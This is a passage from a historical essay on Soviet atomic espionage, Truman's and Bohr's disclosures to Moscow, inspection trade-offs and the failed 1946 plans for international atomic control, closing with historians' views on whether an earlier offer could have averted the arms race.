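| Truman, memoirs | The United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force | He showed no special interest, was glad to hear it, and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese |
| Truman, note on the photograph | The Americans planned to use an explosive of record power against Japan | He smiled and thanked Truman for telling him |
| Byrnes | They had a new bomb, far more destructive than any other, and would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered | He was glad to hear of the bomb and hoped they would use it |
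| Leahy | They had a weapon more potent than anything yet seen in war | He showed no especial interest and seemed not to understand |
| Churchill | (He watched from about five yards away) | He seemed delighted and, Truman said afterwards, asked no questions |

Most of this comes from Truman. Byrnes and Leahy both relied on what he told them afterwards, and Churchill was judging by Stalin's face. Accounts also differ on who was there. Churchill remembered both leaders with their interpreters, but according to OSTI's history, Truman walked over without one.

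The accounts also differ on whether Truman mentioned a bomb and whether he said when he would use it. But he does not call the weapon atomic, refer to Soviet work or propose a later discussion in any of them. He left out the parts of his advisers' script that Stalin could not have learned from spies. Soviet officials already knew more than Truman disclosed, because Merkulov's letter of 10 July had described the bomb.

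Truman was vague even though he thought the weapon was important. The next day, in his *Personal diary*, he called it the most terrible bomb in the history of the world and wrote that it was a good thing neither Hitler's people nor Stalin's had discovered it (Truman, 1945).

Truman was sure that Stalin had missed the point, and wrote on another photograph in the Truman Library that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!" Churchill also concluded that Stalin had no special knowledge of the project. But a leader who already knew about it had good reason to behave as Stalin did, and Truman's wording made this easy because it didn't require an answer.

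The Soviet account comes from memoirs. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who commanded the Soviet forces in Germany, recalled that Stalin told Molotov about Truman's remark the same day. Molotov thought the Americans were trying to strengthen their bargaining position. Stalin laughed and said he would have to talk to Kurchatov about speeding things up. Zhukov wrote this long after Hiroshima, when no loyal marshal would have portrayed Stalin as slow to understand. If the story is true, Truman's remark did reach Stalin as a political message, but he and Molotov took it as a bargaining move at the conference.

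### The Smyth Report

The official history of the Manhattan Project that the Americans published on 12 August went much further. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it at Groves's request. On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein says he can think of no other case in which a country used a new superweapon and immediately published a book on how it had made the weapon.

The civilian scientists behind the Smyth Report thought Americans needed the facts to be good citizens of a democracy, while the army wanted the report to mark the limits of what anyone on the project could now say. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, officials also thought it impossible to keep secret either the basic science or the general nature of the huge factories. The report carried a warning that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission risked severe penalties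 under the Espionage Act.

Groves let Smyth describe which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. Readers learned that the Americans had enriched uranium by more than one method and had made plutonium in large graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Smyth left out the engineering details and the exact nuclear measurements, and he did not mention implosion. Some critics at the time argued that the general picture Groves had released was the valuable part, because a country that knew which methods worked would work out the details itself.

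The critics' point would have applied to a country without spies, but the Soviet leaders had been following the route described in the Smyth Report since 1943, and Kurchatov had already committed to plutonium. They also had a description of the implosion bomb, which the Americans had taken the most care to leave out of the report. The few people who saw the stolen papers probably used the report mainly to check them.

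Most Soviet scientists never saw those papers, as the historians Andreev and Kojevnikov stress in their preface to Terletsky's memoir, *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки* (The Copenhagen Operation of Soviet Intelligence, 1994). Officials rationed the intelligence even to Kurchatov, and his subordinates got less. But managers could give a published American book to any engineer who needed to know what a plutonium plant was for. A state railway publisher issued the Russian translation, *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946), in a large edition that the CIA later noticed.

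Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a labour camp in 1946. He soon summarised it from memory for a scientific society that prisoners had set up in a Moscow jail, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. Historians treat his book with some caution, but if he remembered correctly, a prisoner could read about the American project while the secret police kept the stolen papers from most of the physicists building the Soviet bomb.

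The Soviet translators read the Smyth Report very closely. The army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can choke the reaction as they build up. Somebody in Washington reconsidered, and the sentence was cut from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the versions in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the text in great detail.

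Wellerstein concludes that trying to hide something draws attention to it. The censorship was also incomplete, since one of his readers found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and in a 1947 American government reprint. The sentence may not have told Soviet scientists anything new. Their questions for Bohr in November 1945 included one about whether waste from fission slows a reactor down, so by then they at least suspected the problem.

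There is little sign that Moscow saw the book as a friendly gesture, and it had no strong reason to. Three days before publication, Truman had said on the radio that the United States, Britain and Canada would not reveal how to produce the bomb until the world had found a way to control it. The book was cheap and meant for the American public. Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions a copy that sold for 35 cents. A government that meant to threaten the Soviet Union would have had the same domestic reasons to publish it, so Stalin could learn almost nothing about American intentions from its publication.

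The Soviet government did find a political use for the Smyth Report. When Canada revealed the spy ring at the Ottawa embassy early in 1946, Moscow said it had recalled its military attaché, Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, because members of his staff had behaved improperly. It then complained that the secrets were poor and already available in published works, including Smyth's. Time's *Espionage Red Faces* quotes a wit who said the Russians were complaining that the diamonds were paste. The excuse was also partly false. Alan Nunn May had reported on reactors six months before Smyth's book went on sale, and he had also given the Soviets a sample of enriched uranium.

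### Why Beria chose Bohr

In the autumn of 1945 Beria sent a small team to Copenhagen to question Bohr, who had returned to his institute there. Beria later told Stalin, in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945), that Bohr was well known as progressive-minded and as a staunch supporter of international scientific exchange, and that "this gave us grounds" to try to get information from him about the bomb. Beria therefore treated Bohr's belief in openness as a weakness that his officers could exploit.

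The reason for the mission is less certain. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Kojevnikov suggests that it may have been prompted by a lecture in Copenhagen on 3 October, which the press described as a release of secret information. He also mentions a letter from Bohr to Kapitsa, but that is dated 21 October, the day after Terletsky first heard of the plan. It could have prompted the mission only if Soviet diplomats had known about the letter beforehand.

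Terletsky was an odd person to send. He was a good theoretical physicist, but he worked on statistical physics, and the secret police had hired him only that September to supervise the translation of stolen reports. Four leading atomic physicists gave him a 90-minute lecture and a list of questions to memorize. His English was poor, so an interpreter went with him. Colonel Lev Vasilevsky led the group, which was officially looking for scientific equipment that the Germans had taken from the Soviet Union.

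Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr Told Beria*, thinks Beria wanted a novice to question Bohr because an expert such as Khariton might have revealed through his questions how much Moscow knew. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Terletsky learned early in November that the KGB considered Bohr an agent of British intelligence. If Beria believed that, he would have expected the questions to reach London, which supports Wellerstein's explanation.

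Terletsky also carried a letter of introduction from Kapitsa, which included some general remarks on atomic policy. Bohr had suggested to Roosevelt in 1944 that scientists who had known one another before the war could help their governments understand each other, and the secret police were now using his friendship with Kapitsa as cover.

### The twenty-two questions

Bohr reported the approach before he invited Terletsky to the institute. Powers, replying to the Schecters in The New York Review of Books in September 1994, adds that intelligence agents monitored the visit, and that Bohr's son Aage sat in the room while another son listened from next door. Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* describes documents from that autumn about a supposed Russian plan to abduct him. They show that British officials took the danger seriously, but not that the plan was real.

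Terletsky met Bohr on 14 and 16 November. Aage's presence embarrassed Terletsky so much that he presented the questions as Kapitsa's. Afterwards he and the interpreter went to the Soviet embassy and wrote down what they could remember, so the text that reached Stalin is a reconstruction. The full version is available from the University of Maryland as *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945).

Bohr answered the broad questions freely. He said the Americans had separated uranium by both diffusion and electromagnetic methods, and had succeeded by building well-known types of equipment on an unimaginable scale. He also said he had never seen a plant and did not know the design details.

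Bohr became vague when Terletsky asked for numbers. Asked how many neutrons come out when a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, he said more than two. When pressed for exact figures, he said he could not give them and that they did not matter, though he must have known that they matter a great deal for calculating how much material a bomb needs.

Some of Bohr's answers would have misled a Soviet scientist who had no other sources. He said that spontaneous fission was too rare to affect the calculations, which is reasonable for a reactor but wrong for a plutonium bomb, which needs implosion because of spontaneous fission. Terletsky's last question was whether the bomb used an explosion to compress the material, and Bohr replied that there was no need for it. He also claimed not to know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, and Wellerstein is fairly sure that this was a lie. The other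 misleading answers may also have been evasions, or the interpreter may have garbled the questions.

### Did Bohr go beyond the Smyth Report?

At the end Bohr gave Terletsky a copy of Smyth's book, which Terletsky seems not to have seen before, although it had been published three months earlier. Holloway and most others who have compared the book with the answers think Bohr revealed nothing beyond it. The Federation of American Scientists found a few theoretical remarks that were not in the book, but judged that none was secret and that at least one was wrong. Wellerstein thinks Bohr's figure of "more than two" neutrons per fission may go slightly further than Smyth, who gave only a 1940 estimate of between one and three.

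The Schecters disagreed, arguing that Bohr had given Soviet scientists insight into questions that were troubling them and that Kurchatov had valued the material. Cora's *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II* (2014) goes further and says the mission acquired the missing information for creating the bomb. This is very hard to believe, because Moscow had had a description of the plutonium bomb since June, and Bohr's answer on implosion, the most important part of that design, was misleading.

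Their best evidence is a short assessment by Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*. He wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work, and that the answer on uranium separation had completely satisfied Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had asked about it. He also thought Bohr had made an important remark about the effectiveness of uranium in the bomb, and wanted three theorists, including Lev Landau, to analyse it.

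But Kurchatov had divided the questions into two groups, and he mentioned no definite answers to the second, which asked for physical data and constants. Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov was trying to please Beria. He guesses that the important remark was the one about compression. If so, Kurchatov may have wanted it checked because it contradicted what Fuchs had told him.

Kikoin's satisfaction is more revealing, because Bohr had told him only what anyone could read in Smyth. Bohr's answer was useful only if Soviet scientists did not fully trust the book and wanted to hear the same thing from someone who had been there. Such distrust was common. Terletsky remembered a well-known Moscow professor who read the first newspaper report on Hiroshima and said, with a smile, that it was probably disinformation.

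When a Moscow newspaper published material from the report to Stalin in the 1990s, a senior official of the Russian intelligence service denied that a leading Western scientist had passed on secrets, although the service could have claimed the credit, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb*. Powers thought Terletsky had died believing the mission was a great coup, but Kojevnikov, who interviewed him, reports that he came to think Bohr's answers had contained nothing particularly new.

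Bohr's comments on the hydrogen bomb had a little more effect. He doubted that anyone could build a much more powerful bomb from a different substance. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* explains that his doubts did not remove the Soviet leaders' worries but encouraged them to concentrate on the atomic bomb first. Kurchatov still had physicists study fusion, and they presented their findings on 17 December.

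### What became of Bohr's political message

Bohr tried to use the visit to argue for international control. His longest reply by far was to a question about defence against atomic bombs. He said the only defence was international control over all countries, that no nation could keep the discovery to itself, and that the alternative to control was a war resembling the end of mankind. He welcomed a newspaper report that the British and American leaders were starting to consult the Soviet Union about control, though he was sceptical of such reports.

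All this reached Stalin as the twentieth of 22 answers in an attachment. Beria did not mention it in his covering letter, nor did Kurchatov in his assessment. No reply from Stalin is known.

Terletsky later recalled Bohr saying that every country should have the bomb, with Russia next, because its spread would guarantee peace. The Federation of American Scientists took this seriously enough to compare Bohr with Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could prevent wars. But Terletsky's recollection contradicts the answers he helped write down in 1945. He would hardly have left such a statement out of a report to Stalin, who would have been delighted to read it. More likely, he misremembered Bohr's argument for controlling the bomb as an argument for a Soviet one.

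The visit probably gave Bohr a false impression too. A week earlier he had told the British that Moscow already knew every essential secret and that the Americans were ahead only in production. Then a young physicist came and asked him elementary questions. Wellerstein thinks Bohr could reasonably have concluded that the Soviets did not know much.

### Political message or source of information?

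Beria's officers used Bohr's openness to collect information, but that was their job. An intelligence service would probably have done the same even if its government was eager for an agreement. The mission is therefore weak evidence of how Stalin would have responded to an offer, a decision only he could make.

The better evidence suggests that Soviet leaders did look for political meaning in what the Americans said, and that they interpreted it as pressure. Molotov's supposed comment at Potsdam and the leaders' understanding of Hiroshima both fit this. Ordinary Soviet citizens could reach the same conclusion without access to intelligence reports. Terletsky, who was still finishing his dissertation in August 1945, remembered thinking, when he read the news, that the Americans had got ahead and would now dictate their terms.

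Nobody put a serious proposal to Stalin in 1945, so his response to that year's disclosures doesn't show how he would have taken one. Truman had the authority to make a proposal at Potsdam, but he asked Stalin nothing. Bohr argued for control, but he held no office and was speaking to a man who had come to collect technical data. The Smyth Report released a good deal of technical knowledge without conditions, so Moscow could use it without showing whether it would accept inspectors or limit its own programme.

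The timing also matters, because by the time Terletsky reached Copenhagen, the Soviet crash programme was three months old and Gouzenko had shown Moscow that the West knew about its spying. An offer in 1944 would have reached Stalin before either of these developments, and before the Americans used the bomb.

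## Could spying have made promises of restraint and inspection easier or harder to accept?

Truman's remark at Potsdam and the Smyth Report required nothing of Stalin, but the plans that governments brought to the United Nations in 1946 would have required him to accept both inspection and restraint, meaning a promise to stop making or holding atomic bombs. Soviet spies could have made American restraint easier to accept, since they could report whether the Americans were really stopping. But spying also made inspection less attractive to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to open a country the Americans could not see into, in return for access to plants its spies had already partly described.

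### What each side could see

By the end of 1945 Moscow knew how the American plutonium bomb worked, where the main plants were, and how fast they were making uranium-235 and plutonium. Fuchs had given Harry Gold the production rates in September, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Moscow already had a figure for the weight of the plutonium core, so Soviet physicists could use the plutonium rate to estimate how many bombs the Americans might be building.

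The United States had nothing comparable. In the roundtable that Jackson introduced, Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about the German bomb project only after invading Germany, when they could search laboratories and question scientists. They could not do that in the Soviet Union. On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviets could not build a bomb before the middle of 1951, but they tested one at the end of August 1949.

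Moscow may also have learned about American production from Donald Maclean, who worked at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. In June 1951, a month after Maclean disappeared from Britain, the Foreign Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told parliament that Maclean had dealt with the political side of atomic energy from January 1947 to August 1948, including talks on co-operation between the United States, Britain and Canada. Morrison added that Maclean had no access to confidential technical information (Hansard, 1951).

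Morrison had a strong motive to play down the damage, but even if he was right, Maclean could still have helped Moscow check a promise of restraint. A figure for uranium supplies is more useful for that than a drawing of a bomb. According to Spyscape's *Donald Maclean*, a popular article that draws on a biography by Roland Philipps, Maclean told Moscow that Groves planned to use 600 tons of uranium a year, a sign that production was speeding up.

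The figure would have given Moscow only a very loose idea of the number of bombs. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so 600 tons contain roughly 4,000 kilograms. On Bush's 1942 estimate of 15 to 25 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for 160 to 270 bombs. But no plant could extract all of it, and the plutonium reactors needed much of the uranium. The figure would have been a better check on a promise to stop, because plants that have stopped running don't need more uranium.

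### Using spies to check a promise

Governments have sometimes relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with arms agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a "closed deal", unlike an "open deal", in which a state admits inspectors or reports on itself. The Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships but did not provide for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another".

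The Soviets could have checked some parts of an American promise in the same way. Coe and Vaynman note that plants for making bomb material are usually large, few and hard to disguise, while turning the material into weapons is a small activity that could take place at many military bases. Soviet agents might well have noticed if the reactors at Hanford had kept running. They would have had much less chance of finding a few bombs that the Americans had secretly kept, and even three would have mattered when the whole American stockpile in 1946 was nine.

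Moscow's sources were also getting worse just when it would have needed them. Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946, the month the United Nations began discussing plans for international control. The McMahon Act then cut Britain off from American research, so Soviet agents in Britain could learn less about American plants. Maclean's post in Washington partly made up for this, but he could normally see only what the Americans chose to tell their allies.

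If a spy had told Stalin that Truman was cheating, Stalin could have sped up his own programme, but he could not have accused Truman at the United Nations without putting the spy at risk. If Truman had really halted production, he would not have known that Moscow could see this through its spies.

The spies had no American restraint to report. Maclean's uranium figure pointed to expansion, and the small stockpile was ambiguous, because Washington could have had only nine bombs either by choice or because it could not yet make more. The production rates Fuchs reported would have helped Moscow tell which was true, since they showed what the plants could make.

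### Why a government might refuse inspectors

It is puzzling that states so seldom agree to inspection, since it avoids many of these difficulties and arms races are expensive for everyone. Coe and Vaynman think states are reluctant because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Fear of secret cheating is a common explanation, but they object that thorough enough inspection would catch it.

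In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a new weapon while another state watches it. A deal must give the watcher a good enough chance of catching a cheat, which they call the transparency requirement. But under what they call the security requirement, the watcher must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild the other state than to keep the deal.

Invented numbers can show how strict the transparency requirement may be. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance each year of secretly completing a weapon, and each year's attempt uses resources worth 1 unit. The state values having the weapon 100 units more than the conflict that would follow if the other side caught it cheating. If future gains are not discounted, the state gains an average of 9 units from a year of cheating.

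Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth up to 20 units to this state, which it loses if its cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because the watcher detects the work beforehand. Cheating is no longer worthwhile if it comes to light at least 45 per cent of the time, so the watcher needs a 39 per cent chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded. If the state could build twice as quickly, with a 20 per cent chance of success each year, the watcher would need a 94 per cent chance.

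Inspectors can achieve a detection rate like that with enough access, but no deal is possible if they need more access than the other state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and show that without it the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The theory also implies that a government may refuse inspectors even if it has no forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam's palaces and the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. Many American officials took the refusals as proof that Iraq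 was hiding weapons.

Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower ones. At one missile factory, a sensor could identify the banned missiles without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

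### What inspection would have cost

The Soviet Union of 1946 had much more to hide than its bomb project. Inspectors looking for uranium would have had to visit mines where Beria's police used prisoners, and they would have seen how much damage the war had done. They would also have learned where the atomic plants were, information the Americans would have needed if they planned to bomb them.

Most of the evidence that Soviet leaders thought this way comes from later years. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1963 paper written for the American arms control agency, which concluded that Moscow's main objection to inspection was that it might reveal targets, and that its second was to having an authority on Soviet territory that it did not control. A contributor to War on the Rocks similarly argues that President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let the two countries fly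 over each other's territory would have given the Americans a mass of intelligence when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was.

Spying made the exchange look even worse for Moscow. But inspectors at Hanford or Oak Ridge might still have noticed engineering details that Fuchs never saw, and the Soviets needed that kind of help most.

Inspection also became a better bargain for Moscow as it lost its sources. In 1951 the CIA thought that inspections would give the Americans more general information, because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviets would "gain heavily" in atomic research, where their intelligence was limited. By then Fuchs was in prison. The CIA could have been wrong about how much Moscow still knew, as American officials had been before, but Moscow would probably have learned more from inspection in 1951 than in 1946.

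The thefts should in principle have made the Americans readier to admit Soviet inspectors, because they had less left to protect, but most American officials did not know that. In April 1946 the American embassy in Moscow warned the State Department that even a joint conference of scientists might give the Soviets more information than the government wanted to release, because American scientists would probably be too high-minded (State Department, 1946). That June, James E. Doyle told Dean Acheson that other officials thought the United States itself might not want "unhampered inspection" of its military bases and factories (Doyle, 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*).

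### The plans of 1946

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Moscow insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States.

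The Americans began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. In its letter in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee wrote that an agency with "merely police-like powers" would offer little hope of security if national programmes continued alongside it. International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium plant run by a government would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

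International ownership would have made the trade-off worse for Stalin, though, because foreign managers would have worked permanently in Soviet mines and factories. The report deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that the Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union. When Baruch presented his version to the United Nations on 14 June, he added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and leave enforcement for later.

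| Proposal | How others would check | Penalties and veto | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | An international authority would own and run the dangerous plants, with some inspection | Left open on purpose | In stages |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | As above | Certain punishment, which no member could veto | Control first, with American reductions following stage by stage |
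| Gromyko's proposal, June 1946 | To be settled later | The veto would remain | A ban on atomic weapons first |
| Soviet proposal, November 1946 | Inspection bodies within the system of the Security Council | The veto would remain | Still a ban first |

As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the Americans insisted on an agreement about control before they reduced their stockpile, while the Soviets wanted a ban before any meaningful talks. Each side's preferred order made the other side take the first risk. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone had agreed how to inspect the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's, the Soviets would have admitted outsiders while the Americans still had bombs. If the talks had then collapsed, the outsiders would still have known what they had seen.

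Banning atomic weapons before setting up inspections, as Gromyko proposed, was especially risky for Washington because the Soviet Union had better intelligence. Soviet agents would have had some chance of finding out whether the Americans were obeying the ban, but the Americans would have had almost no way to check on the Soviet Union. The Americans could not have based their objection on this difference, since they didn't know how good the Soviet sources were.

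The veto raised a separate problem, because a state can let inspectors in and still want a say in what happens when they find something. Acheson thought the public had confused inspection with enforcement, and Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him arguing in the autumn of 1946 for a clear distinction between them. Baruch's plan tied them together. Stalin would have had to open the country to inspectors and also give up his power to block any punishment that followed, at a time when his own bomb project was growing fast.

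The Americans probably no longer expected him to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. The administration was partly responsible for its own disappointment, but a private conversation that October would have added to it. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the Americans stopped making bombs.

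### Stalin approves an inspection clause

Even so, Soviet policy on inspection changed that autumn, at least on paper. At the end of September the commission's scientific committee reported that effective control of atomic energy was "technologically feasible". The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) noted that a Soviet representative had signed the report, and expressed hope that the signature was the first sign of a change in Moscow.

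Two weeks later, on 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria to complain about its "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because Moscow appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. Holloway summarises this letter and the secret cables that Molotov and Stalin exchanged over the next two months in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

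On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway doubts that the timing was a coincidence. The next day Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

American delegates replied that the Soviet proposals did not mention control. On 7 November Molotov therefore asked Stalin to let him add a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system and for special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later. His only comment was that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms, because only atomic inspection would be permanent.

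This was a real change in what the Soviet government was willing to say, but it would have required little of Stalin. The inspection bodies would have been part of a system in which he had a veto. The proposal addressed Skobeltsyn's complaint about appearances, but it left open what the inspectors could visit, including whether foreigners would ever enter a Soviet atomic plant.

Stalin also had a chance to discuss the subject with the Americans in private. Dekanozov (1946) reported in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, had returned from Washington with Truman's views on control and wanted to present them to Stalin and take his answer back to Truman. Holloway does not mention such a meeting, and the talks went on as before. On 31 December the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the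 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could still veto it in the Security Council.

In November 1948, the Soviet delegation's draft instructions stated that a proposed system of quotas for atomic production was useless unless governments first prohibited atomic weapons. Spies can check a limit on production more easily than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides already have many. If Moscow had wanted a promise that its agents could check, quotas should have interested it. But quotas would also have limited Soviet production, and the first Soviet production reactor had reached full power that June.

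### What the documents show about intelligence

None of this directly shows that spying shaped Soviet policy on international control. The strongest link is that Skobeltsyn addressed his letter to Beria as well as Molotov, so Soviet policy on inspection and the stolen American figures both reached Beria. But in Holloway's account of the cables, neither Molotov nor Stalin mentions American production, agents' reports, or what inspectors might see in the Soviet Union.

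Holloway explains the cables without reference to spying. With the crash programme already under way, Stalin wanted to stop the Americans gaining politically from their monopoly. It made sense for him to attack the Baruch Plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

Gromyko took the same view forty years later. He was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Gromyko was speaking long after the events and conveniently blamed both sides equally, but he had presented the Soviet proposal himself, and the Soviet programme never slowed down during the talks.

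If Gromyko was right, no report about American production would have persuaded Stalin to accept inspectors. Intelligence may still have made it easier for him to refuse. Knowing how few bombs the Americans had, he could let the talks drag on while Kurchatov built reactors. He would have had more reason to bargain in 1946 if he had believed the Americans already had hundreds.

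## Would an earlier offer have prevented the race?

An earlier offer would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. Soviet records now show fairly clearly that Stalin badly wanted one, which is the main consideration. An offer might still have made the rivalry that followed less bitter, depending on how much of the hostility came from American secrecy rather than from the bomb itself or from quarrels over Poland and Germany. Nobody has found a good way to separate these causes.

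### Historians who see a lost chance

The American historian Martin Sherwin was writing in 1973, when the Soviet files were closed and the decrypted cables were still secret. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, he wrote that if the bomb's effect on relations with Moscow really worried Roosevelt "to death", Roosevelt did nothing about it and never explored whether the Soviets might cooperate. According to a memorial from the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations (SHAFR, 2022), Sherwin's later book *A World Destroyed* traces both the bombing of Japan and the start of the nuclear rivalry to decisions that Truman's government made despite the scientists' warnings.

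Bernstein largely agreed with Sherwin. In 1975 he called wartime atomic policy one of several "missed opportunities" to reach limited agreements and find out whether the two countries could cooperate, though he considered it only one cause of the Cold War. He thought that without the bomb, the Americans would have been more cautious and less demanding after Japan's surrender, especially over Eastern Europe. The alliance would still have broken down, but "an uneasy truce" might have been possible. His argument concerns the bomb's effect on American demands, and telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 would not necessarily have reduced those demands.

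McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, published *Danger and Survival* in 1988. According to a New York Review of Books essay on the book, he called Roosevelt "the largest single cause" of the lack of serious communication with Moscow before Hiroshima, and Churchill the next largest. He also thought that after the war nobody seriously considered a modest deal that would have let the Soviets make bombs but limited their numbers and uses on both sides. That deal is the most interesting of the lost chances, because Stalin would not have had to give up the bomb.

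Bundy reconstructed decisions and then asked how they might have gone otherwise. *Thermonuclear Thucydides* (1988), a Los Angeles Times review of his book, objects that he assumed a president could manage Congress and public opinion. Roosevelt could have spoken to Stalin without consulting Congress, but no president could have signed a treaty allowing the Soviets a share of the world's atomic bombs without a fight at home.

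Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, places the lost chance in September 1945, when Stimson wanted a "covenant" between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Under it, the Soviets would stop work on their own bomb, and the Americans would share information on peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb in war. Chace thinks that a direct approach by Washington, followed by a Soviet response, would have made the Cold War "substantially different".

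At the cabinet meeting of 21 September, Stimson said he wanted to share basic science with the Soviets, but not the design of the bomb. Dean Acheson supported him. But the discussion turned to whether to "give" the Soviets the bomb, and the next day the newspapers wrongly reported that a cabinet member had proposed doing so. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, preferred to take the matter to the United Nations, and nobody made the direct approach.

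Chace quotes the best evidence against his own hopes. In August 1945 Stalin told Kurchatov to provide the bomb quickly because "it will remove a great danger from us". Stimson's covenant would have left only the Americans with working plants that could make bombs, which was the danger Stalin meant. Chace thinks Stalin might have changed his mind, but he offers no Soviet evidence for this and does not discuss the spying.

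### Historians who doubt it

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he was "very much of the Niels Bohr view" when he began *Stalin and the Bomb* but no longer held it when he finished. He found it hard to imagine Stalin treating the bomb as a common threat and a basis for cooperation, and pointed out that Truman did not see it that way either. Carnegie Quarterly quotes the book's verdict that "even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb". Even if the Americans had given up all thought of using it for political pressure, Stalin would still have counted it as part of their power.

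Most of the evidence for Stalin's determination dates from after Hiroshima, which weakens this argument. In 1944 he was giving the Soviet project little money and few people, so perhaps he had not yet made up his mind. But his low interest could also mean that he saw nothing urgent to negotiate about.

British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the British and American governments trusted each other far more than either trusted Stalin. Yet Chace writes that by November 1945 Britain was prepared to develop its own bomb. If Britain still wanted a bomb after that partnership, a private word from Roosevelt would hardly have stopped Stalin from wanting one.

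Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. One cause was the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, which would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources and no equivalent American step. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that under the plan they would have to show both at once.

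Support for international control was also weak in both capitals, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances might have led to control, such as rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces, or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. They do not include earlier disclosure in their examples. But they are considering only whether the two countries could have agreed on international control, so their conclusion does not rule out the milder rivalry that Bernstein had in mind.

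| Historian | Published | Evidence available | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwin | 1973 | Neither Venona nor the Soviet records | Roosevelt never explored Soviet cooperation |
| Bernstein | 1975 | Neither, but he used Stimson's diary on the spying | A missed chance of limited agreements |
| Bundy | 1988 | Neither | Nobody seriously tried a modest limit on numbers |
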